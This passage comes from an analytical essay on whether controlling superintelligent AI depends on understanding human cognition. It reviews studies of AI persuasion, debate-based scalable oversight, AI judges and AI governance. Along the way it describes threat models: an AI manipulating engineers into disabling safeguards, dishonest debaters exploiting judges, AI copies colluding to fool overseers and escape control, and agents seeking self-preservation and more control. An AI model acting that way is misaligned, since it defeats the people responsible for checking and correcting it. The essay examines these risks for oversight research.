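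The argument about brains is much looser than the one about pinball. How long a forecast stays accurate depends on the size of the initial error as well as on how fast it grows. If an error of one part in a hundred million grew 2.7-fold every half second, it would take about nine seconds to become as large as the thing measured. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Recordings of its electrical activity are unpredictable, but researchers can rarely tell whether chaos or noise is the cause. Much of what people do is also easy to predict. Someone who hears her name called will usually turn round, whatever her neurons were doing a second earlier.

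Still, raising the limit from one second to nine would barely help a plan that relied on simulating somebody's exact mood next week. AI Impacts has in mind the kind of story where a confined AI says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice, and a long chain of consequences ends with microscopic factories that can kill everyone. Chaos is a good reason to think nothing could plan such a chain.

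### Planning without exact forecasts

A machine could use people without predicting what any one of them will do. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, though in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably. A fraudster who sends a million messages and expects one reply per thousand can count on about a thousand replies without knowing who will answer. An attacker who needs one particular guard to open a door benefits less from such statistics, but many plans would work with any of several guards.

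A planner can also avoid the parts of a problem where chaos matters. According to AI Impacts, professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They get most of their points where the ball's motion is predictable. A superintelligence could likewise choose plans that rely on a software flaw over plans that rely on somebody's mood.

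A machine could also adjust its approach in response to its target. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, if they keep adjusting what they do each day. A conversation allows such adjustments every minute. If one argument fails, the persuader can hear the objection and try another. Chaos is therefore less of an obstacle to a system that talks to its target every day than to one that sends a single message meant to have an exact effect months later.

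The invincibility claim does not require a machine that foresees everything. Heninger and Johnson's argument from chaos rules out such a machine, but one that was far from omniscient could still outmatch people. Chaos limits human planners too, and they have still reached the Moon. A chess grandmaster can beat a beginner without foreseeing every move the beginner will make. Chaos would protect humanity from a cleverer machine only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and continuing progress in science and engineering suggests that they have not. Heninger and Johnson themselves say that there are undoubtedly many tasks at which a machine could be far better than people.

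### Intelligence and long-term goals

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. In AI Impacts' summary of their view, detailed prediction is possible over short periods, which a cleverer planner can exploit, but over long periods even the best planner has to rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons. An AI that ran a company might then have no advantage over a human chief executive who used AI advisers for short-term tasks.

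That would be good news for human control, since people could delegate the detailed work and keep the strategic decisions without falling behind. AI Impacts finds the argument interesting but objects that the length of time matters less than how chaotic or complex the system is. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, while the pinball's path becomes unpredictable within seconds. AI Impacts adds that good rules of thumb are hard to find and use well, so long-term planning still takes skill, even though each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit.

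The Swedish data have another explanation. If chief executives need charm as well as intelligence, and few candidates have a lot of both, companies will often choose someone charming who is less intelligent than the average doctor. Intelligence could still be very useful in the job. The data also cover only people, and the differences in ability among people may be far smaller than the difference between a person and a superintelligence.

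AI Impacts therefore thinks it unlikely that people with specialised AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence. The argument gives some reason to expect the machine's lead to be smaller than one might think, but not to expect it to be close to zero. Even a small lead can be enough if it recurs in every decision, just as a player who wins 55% of games will probably win a long match.

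### A model trained on ten million choices

Psychologists have tested how well a machine can predict people without simulating their neurons. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama that they trained further on the results of 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices.

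The researchers rewrote each experiment as text. A typical transcript explained a game with two slot machines, then listed which machine the participant chose each time and what it paid. They trained Centaur to predict only the choices in these transcripts. They left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained an additional set 0.15% as large. Training took about five days on one processor.

They then tested Centaur on participants it had not seen, using the logarithmic score that developers use for language models. Centaur averaged −0.44 per choice. Models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment averaged −0.56, and Llama without the extra training averaged −0.58. Roughly speaking, Centaur assigned a probability of 0.64 to the choice a participant made, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. Centaur's lead was modest, but it held in all but one of the experiments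 compared.

Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. In one, participants chose among three options, while a similar game in the training data had two. Centaur scored −0.42, Llama −0.62 and the specialised model −0.98. Binz and colleagues had also deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training. On questions of this kind, Centaur scored −1.65 and Llama −1.92.

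Another test used economic games in which some moves came from people and others from an artificial agent with matching statistics. Centaur predicted 64% of the human moves correctly but only 35% of the artificial ones. This suggests it had learned something specific to people, not just about choices in general.

Centaur had little information about any one person. Its input included the participant's earlier choices in the session, but usually not their age, personality or income. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge that their data are strongly biased towards people from Western, educated and wealthy societies. Choosing between slot machines is very different from deciding whether to help an AI escape, so Centaur's success does not show that a machine could predict the second.

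### Prediction without explanation

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue that it leads away from one, because it models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. A theory has to rule some things out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows events to become easier to remember as time passes, but Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce data showing that pattern.

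Other critics found that Centaur does not perform like a person. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found in tests that the model's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a human's. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that it could recall far more digits than a person can and respond at superhuman speed. Oh and Linzen (2026) see a similar problem in language models generally, which now predict the next word much better than human readers can. A model can therefore become less like a person as it becomes more capable.

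Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, raise a problem that matters more to a would-be manipulator. Predicting someone's next choice from their previous ones is easier than producing a whole series of realistic choices. Suppose a participant picks slot machine A 53 times and then, after the payoffs change, picks machine B 47 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices that follow the first. But a simulated participant that followed this rule would never switch machines, even after the payoffs changed.

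Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play such a game on its own. Its choices changed only slightly when the payoffs reversed, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine. Llama predicted the next choice less accurately but adapted more like a human learner. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur was much more likely than people to keep applying a rule after it had changed. But Binz and colleagues had earlier reported humanlike results when Centaur played on its own, including in one of the games that Namazova and colleagues used.

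A machine would need the harder ability if it were to rehearse a conversation on an artificial person. Evidence from Namazova and colleagues suggests that Centaur would be unreliable for such rehearsals. They object to its unrealistic behaviour rather than its lack of a theory. They say an opaque simulator of people could be as useful as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, if it behaved realistically.

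A model that predicts behavior without explaining it can still help people find an explanation. In one experiment, participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues used another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices, which was that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the best expert's opinion to break ties. This rule predicted worse than Centaur did, so the researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur predicted correctly. In these, people had sided with a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. A new rule that weighed both considerations was understandable to people and predicted the choices as well as Centaur did.

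In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from fifty experiments in which Centaur stood in for the participants. Tests on ten experiments with real people showed that such theories can also apply to humans. Machines may therefore contribute to the science of the mind that, according to the prerequisite claim, people need. But the machine predicted people before anyone, including its makers, could explain them, which counts against the claim's converse.

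### Personal details against facts

Experiments on persuasion show how much knowing about a person helps a machine persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

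The study tested three ways of tailoring the arguments to the individual. The first gave the model the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. The other two used this information and nine further details, such as age, gender and party, to train the model or to choose among its possible replies. On average, tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

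Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points further than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. This gain was more than five times as large as the one from tailoring. Some techniques based on psychology did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive, including moral reframing, in which the persuader presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Across strategies, each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify or refute was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

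Across the whole study, 81% of these claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the model was told to use information. But the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive.

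*Artificial Influence* (2023) anticipated that an AI would have another advantage because it could write many drafts and use the one most likely to work. Hackenburg and colleagues built such a system by training a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a listener's opinion, then having it choose among at least 12 drafts at every turn. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. A small one became at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

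The program that chose the drafts is a predictive model. It learned from thousands of earlier listeners which replies tend to work, but nobody gave it a theory of why those replies work.

### AI against champion debaters

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three experiments used ten British policy questions. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best, and the most successful human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with an ordinary chat about a non-political topic.

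| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | about 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
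| AI models | – | instructions to use information | about 12.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. No individual human had a higher estimated persuasiveness than the AI.

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

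Hackenburg and colleagues found that holding the AI to human message length and speed made much more difference. In the first experiment, the debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write one, while the AI had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Under the new limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers could not tell whether each fact added to the effect, whether more facts raised the chance that one would suit the listener, or whether people took a long list as a sign of a strong case.

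In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

Most of this influence faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

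### What a persuader has to know

The AI beat the debaters by supplying more information faster, not by knowing more about each listener. This kind of persuasion therefore doesn't require a detailed model of the individual mind, let alone an explanation of how brains work. In its strict form, the converse claim is false even for persuasion, where it seemed strongest.

Some knowledge of people probably did help the AI persuade them. Even at human speed, it tied with coached champions, which takes skill at arguing with people. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, much of it written to persuade. The AI could also learn about each listener from their replies and answer their objections. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed 200-word message. That gain may have come partly from adapting to the listener and partly from having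 room for more facts.

The experiments on tailoring also used fairly short profiles, with ten or so details about each person. A system that had read someone's private messages for years might find arguments that such a profile would not suggest, and it could use the person's secrets to threaten them. The small gain from tailoring therefore shows that a machine can be very persuasive without detailed personal data, but not that such data would be useless to a hostile machine.

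These results also don't show that an AI could get people to do anything. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and risked at most £1. Persuading an engineer to disable a safeguard, or a group of people to hide a crime, means overcoming their fear of punishment and the suspicions of their colleagues. But a machine might need to persuade only one engineer out of many.

### Protecting people from persuasion

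Tailoring arguments to individuals makes them only slightly more persuasive. This suggests that keeping personal data private would do little to protect people from an AI that argues well, though it may still help against fraud and blackmail.

Telling people that a message was written by AI may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Their own participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences cannot screen out falsehoods, accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy the models.

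In the laboratory, limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages reduced its persuasiveness to that of the best humans. Nobody has shown that such limits would work as a public safeguard. A company could apply them to its own chatbot, but a hostile user could run an open-source model without them, and an AI held to human speed could still talk to millions of people at once.

Another approach is to restrict whom a machine can reach. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messaging platforms can require users to prove who they are, and that even a very persuasive AI cannot influence people it cannot contact. It may also struggle to hold the attention of those it does reach, since most people don't want a fourteen-minute political argument unless they are paid for it. Within an organisation, managers could decide which employees may talk to a powerful system and require a second person,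 who has not talked to it, to approve any irreversible action.

Waiting several months before acting on an AI's advice would probably help too, because the effect fades, although few decisions can wait that long. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, but participants had only a few such conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it, and many people already talk to chatbots every day.

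None of these defences requires an explanation of how the brain works, but choosing among them requires knowledge of human error, because intuition is a poor guide to what protects people. Labels sound as if they should work, and most people probably believe they can tell when someone is making things up. The same knowledge matters for people who check an AI's work, since they can also mistake a fluent argument for a sound one.

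## Experiments with human judges of more capable systems

AI companies train their models partly on human preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and say which they prefer, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the training rewards fluency, and their mistakes end up in the model.

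Psychologists know a good deal about such mistakes. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, that a number people have just seen can distort their estimates, and that people often stop searching once they find something good enough. They argue that these tendencies also distort the ratings companies use for training. Their paper proposes a workshop to recruit psychologists to the subject, so they had a reason to stress the problem. But professional experience does not seem to remove these errors. *Man and machine* (2026) lists experiments in which professional judges, as well as jurors, gave too much weight to an arbitrary starting figure, or thought an event had been easy to foresee once they knew it had happened.

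Experiments with human judges are the best practical case for the second version of the prerequisite claim, that people must understand human cognition to make human overseers reliable. A person who checks an AI's work is part of the safety system, and engineers usually want to know how often each part fails. One way to reduce the person's errors is to give them expert help. But if the work is beyond every human expert, the helper has to be another AI, which could also mislead the person.

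### Debate between two AIs

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to train AI systems on the answers people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and someone to point out their biases. Nobody can collect such answers directly. Debate, a method Irving and two colleagues had proposed the year before, is meant to approximate them.

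1. Someone asks a question that the judge, a person, cannot reliably answer alone.
2. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers.
3. They take turns giving reasons, rebutting each other and pointing out anything that might mislead the judge.
4. The judge reads the transcript and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner, so both systems get better at winning.

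This procedure produces true answers only if the truth is easier to defend to that judge than a lie, because it does not reward honesty for its own sake.

In one of Irving and Askell's examples, a judge asks two AIs where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska AI objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali AI replies that an express service takes only two weeks, the Alaska AI has no answer, and Bali wins. The judge did not have to think of the passport problem or know how to solve it. If the express service did not exist, the Alaska AI could have said so, and the judge could have looked it up. The Bali AI would then have lost, so it had a reason not to invent the service.

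The debate was short, but it can still settle the question, because a skilled debater raises the objection most likely to succeed. If that objection fails, the judge has some reason to think the others would have failed too.

Irving and Askell also built a game in which two people see a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. One player tells the truth, the other lies, and each may show the judge a single pixel at the end. The honest player tries to narrow the disagreement to smaller and smaller parts of the picture until one pixel exposes the lie. If each exchange halved the disputed area, 20 exchanges would narrow a million-pixel picture to a single pixel, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The honest player usually won in informal play, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because human liars are slow to invent details and an AI might not be.

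Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. Debate would help a judge who drops a bias once somebody points it out, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it, and training would reinforce that behavior. They guessed that there might be a threshold of ability above which debate improves judges' answers and below which it makes them worse. They did not know which side of it people were on, so they asked social scientists to find out, using human debaters until AI systems were good enough.

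In one of their own first attempts, a debate on theoretical computer science, the judge chose the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed. They let judges ask questions in the next debate, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. In OpenAI's later studies, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous words or by building long arguments whose flaw was very hard to find. The researchers proposed cross-examination as a remedy for the ambiguity.

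### Accuracy with and without an opponent

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates did not help judges in 2022. Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success when debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models made weaker judges more accurate, and so did making the debaters more persuasive, as one would expect if the truth is easier to defend. But Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

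Two newer studies tested people who began with false beliefs. Both compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, correct or not.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. They chose 68 judges from 650 candidates; half accepted mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptical. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides using sources, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

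Carro and colleagues chose ten subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each participant judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could apply what they learned in one to another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, and each side of a debate had three turns of up to 100 words. Roughly half of the 507 participants across five experiments began with a false belief about the general subject. Carro and colleagues later regrouped some of the answers to see how well panels would have done by voting.

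| Claims | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19 | debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

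Consultancy did not help in either study, and the COVID-19 data show why. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the AI argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Across all consultancies, judges ended with the right answer about 84% of the time when the AI defended the truth and about 37% of the time when it did not. A person with one AI adviser therefore depends heavily on the adviser's honesty, which is what an overseer is supposed to check.

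Debate reduced this dependence. It also made judges' confidence more realistic, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one adviser. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancies.

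The gains were still modest. Among sceptical judges, the advantage of debate over consultancy in the COVID-19 study was small enough to be due to chance. In the newer study, the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but these judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only a little above it. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. If all 92 had guessed at random, they would have got at least 53 right about one time in eleven.

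Voting did better. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, so voting can also reduce accuracy. Weighting votes by confidence can let a minority answer win. If two judges choose one answer with confidence 40 and 45, and a third chooses the other with confidence 90, the third judge's answer wins by 90 to 85. This helps only if confident judges are more often right, as they were after a debate. Judges who gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the sample.

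### Judges facing much stronger debaters

None of these human judges faced a debater trained to defeat them. Irving and Askell stressed that the important test is against the best possible debaters, because a liar who practises may find a strategy that a beginner misses. A debater could practise on a judge with predictable habits, as the Go adversary did on KataGo. Carro and colleagues reported that AI systems trained through debate with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, debate training led to less exploitation of the judge than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

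Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treat it as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. Each player has a general rating g and a separate rating E for skill at the particular game:

- E = E₁ if g is below a minimum g₁, because the player cannot play properly;
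- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂;
- E = E₂ if g is above g₂, because the player has nothing left to learn.

The number α measures how much general ability helps in this game. With α = 0.5, a system that gained 200 points in general ability would gain 100 points in its game rating. The Elo formula used in chess then converts the gap between the overseer's game rating and its opponent's into the overseer's chance of winning.

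If the gap is too large for one step, people could use a trusted system to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of each step's chance. Four steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed about 66% of the time. Adding a step makes each contest easier but creates another opportunity to fail, and researchers can use the model to calculate the best number of steps.

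Engels and colleagues tested debate by having AI models judge other AI models. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This is encouraging, since both debaters improve together and can expose each other's lies. But with a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who guessed.

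The estimate is only a rough guide to human oversight because it extends trends from 2025 AI models and uses no human judges. It also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but two copies of a system that both wanted to escape human control might cooperate to fool the judge.

### What a government programme asks of psychologists

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds research on human judges through its Alignment Project, which awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025. AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, starts from the problem that AI models depend on human ratings but produce work the raters cannot properly assess. For example, a person may not be able to tell from reading code whether it will run.

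The agenda assumes that each piece of work really is good or bad, even if nobody can see this at first. It asks how to design a procedure that rewards good work although the individual raters are biased, inattentive or ignorant. Economists call this mechanism design, which means choosing the rules so that imperfect participants still produce a good result. AISI wants researchers to find out, among other things:

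- whether it helps to count confident ratings more, pool several people's ratings or let people talk first;
- how much time raters should spend on easy and hard cases;
- which questions best expose a stronger system's mistakes;
- whether people ignore AI assistants or follow them slavishly;
- whether non-experts can judge an AI's reliability from its tone, as they sometimes can with human experts.

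Carro and colleagues have begun to answer the first of these. Weighting votes by confidence helped, but discussion after the debate did not, since 63.0% of people were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Earlier studies had found that discussion could make groups much more accurate, so its effect may depend on the task, and nobody could have determined it by intuition.

AISI also wants people to try out new oversight methods before AI systems are able to use them. One proposed version of debate is meant to counter the kind of long arguments whose hidden flaws OpenAI's judges missed. Mathematical theory supports this version, and AISI's agenda includes a call for tests with human participants.

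### Knowing the errors without knowing the brain

Such a procedure can need little theory. Double-entry book-keeping, for example, catches clerks' errors without explaining why they make them, because each transaction is entered in two accounts and the totals disagree if a clerk slips. Similarly, researchers found by comparing results that an opposing debater helps judges and a lone adviser does not. Irving and Askell thought that comparisons showing one form of debate to be reliably better than another were more likely to hold for future systems than any absolute measure of accuracy.

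Most of AISI's questions therefore require knowledge of human error. The agenda also includes the question of which mental and social processes make oversight easier or harder, but researchers can work on its practical questions before answering that one. Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University whom AISI quotes, puts the case more strongly, saying that cognitive science offers "essential insights into human intelligence" for developing aligned AI. He may be right that these insights would be valuable, but in this short statement he does not argue that aligned AI cannot be developed without them.

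A better argument for wanting a theory is that experiments reveal only the errors somebody has thought to test. A superintelligent debater might find a way of misleading people that no human has ever used, and a good theory of how people reason might let researchers predict it. However, researchers could also train debaters to mislead volunteers and study whatever worked, as the attackers did with KataGo. This would need many volunteers and strict safeguards, and it might come too late because the systems would already have to be close to the dangerous level. A theory would be a real advantage, but nobody has shown that it is necessary.

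Debate could work even without knowledge of human error, since people might happen to be good enough judges. But unless someone had tested them, nobody would have good grounds for relying on the method.

### When the judge is a whole society

Legislatures, courts and voters also oversee experts who know more than they do. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this works only because the two sides think in roughly comparable ways. Rost, the sole author of this preprint, runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. He sets out six conditions for acceptable authority, applies each to an existing institution, and then applies all six to an imagined superintelligence. He assumes that the superintelligence has a limited mandate, such as checking compliance with treaties, that people can formally suspend it, and that it tries to do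 its job.

| Condition | Existing case | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | a secret risk-scoring program in criminal sentencing | structural failure; needs new political theory |
| Accountability: the authority must explain itself and face sanctions | central banks | depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | depends on technical progress |
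| Non-domination: people can contest its power even if it behaves well | European Commission | structural failure; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity: it acts only where lower levels cannot | national parliaments' right to object to EU laws | structural failure; better design might help |
| Resilience: the rest of the system survives its failure | financial regulation after 2008 | structural failure; better design might help |

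Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability itself, however people build the machine. Such a failure would remove the kind of checks that legislators have on central banks. Legislators cannot do a central banker's work, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor with the help of their own economists, and appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. With a superintelligence, all of them could fail together, because each depends on the overseers being able to tell whether the system is doing well. The system might even influence the figures people use to measure its performance.

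A limited mandate might not stay limited. Legislators who saw the machine succeed at one task could vote to give it another, and a crisis could lead to a third. Even if every step were democratic, people could end up with little left to decide.

One objection is that Rost builds his conclusion into the test. His conditions come from democratic theory, in which citizens are expected to follow the reasons for decisions, and his machine by definition reasons in ways they cannot follow. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, so not everything fails the test. Those results show that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but not that it is a fair test of a machine.

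Rost also gives too little attention to the difference between finding an answer and justifying it. He argues that a superintelligence would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people can understand. But a mathematician may find a proof through an intuition that nobody else shares and then write it out in steps that others can check. Debate is an attempt to do the same for questions without proofs. If it worked, people could understand a machine's reasons for an answer even if they couldn't understand the thinking that produced it. Rost allows that some of the difficulty may come from a lack of tools for reading AI systems, in which case his verdict on legitimacy would change.

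His argument gives little support to the claim that people must understand human cognition to control superintelligent systems. In his scenario, people cannot follow the machine, and a complete account of their own minds would not by itself change that. Two of his suggestions would work without such an account: several AI systems could check one another, and people could restrict the machine to tasks where they can judge the results.

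### Replacing the human judge

If people are the weak part of the procedure, AI judges could replace them. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the profiles and beliefs of different kinds of people. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people more reliably than it helps AI judges, but their AI judges often made fewer errors to begin with. Without a planted belief, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before the debates and 90% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, still well above the 65% that people reached with the best voting method.

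However, the models may have read about these subjects in training, so their scores do not show how they would judge a question that nobody has answered. They could also keep a false belief after hearing a debate. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief in its instructions, it was right only 13% of the time before the debates and 8% afterwards.

AI judges have biases of their own. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that one small model changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while stronger models changed 12% to 15%. The benefit of adding more AI judges is limited because they tend to make the same mistakes. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, panels made up of copies of one model scored from 0.66 to 0.97. Mixing different models did not make the errors independent either. This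 may be why Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement when they expanded AI panels from three judges to seven. People would also need a reason to trust the AI judges, and testing the judges requires questions whose answers people already know.

Formal proof replaces the human judge more completely, because a program that checks proofs is not susceptible to flattery or fatigue. Irving and Askell would not object, since they meant debate for questions with no other source of truth and would train directly on such a source where one exists. Such methods are the most likely counterexamples to the second version of the prerequisite claim.

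But someone still has to decide what to prove. A program can confirm that a medical AI never exceeds a given dose, but a doctor has to choose that dose, and the proof won't reveal a mistake in the choice. Other questions have no agreed answer to prove. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes debates on subjective questions, where nobody can measure the judge's accuracy because neither the judge nor the debaters have a correct answer to go by.

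An AI judge could predict what most people would say about such a question, but the prediction would repeat their errors, and people might want to change their minds. For cases where people disagree, Irving and Askell suggest that an AI should choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or wait while people deliberate further. They admit that waiting is not always possible, as when a car's brakes fail and the driver has to swerve. People would have to decide in advance what the AI should do in such cases.

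## Proposals to give AI human social instincts

A machine that cared about people might treat them well even when nobody could check its work. The third version of the prerequisite claim is that people must understand human cognition before they can give a machine such motives. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, wants superintelligent machines to have "maternal instincts". Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, is trying to find out how the brain produces compassion so that programmers could write something similar into an AI.

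### Hinton's mothers and babies

Hinton presented his idea in August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. He expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, Fortune (2025) reported. He wants developers to stop trying to dominate such systems and instead make them care about people. His model is a mother and her baby, the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said, according to another article in Fortune (2025). Entrepreneur reports that he does not know how to make AI systems care about people technically.

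A baby influences its mother by crying, which she finds hard to ignore and which gets her out of bed at night. But if influence is enough to count as control, there are many other cases. A cat can get its owner to open a door. The parasite Toxoplasma has no brain, yet infected rats lose some of their fear of cats, which helps the parasite get into cats, where it breeds.

If control means a lasting ability to direct, correct or stop someone, a baby has very little control over its mother. It cannot overrule her about a medicine or replace her with someone more careful. Shareholders have much more control in this sense, because they can replace a company's board even if they don't understand its factories. So do voters, who can remove a government that employs vaccine scientists even though they could not design a vaccine themselves.

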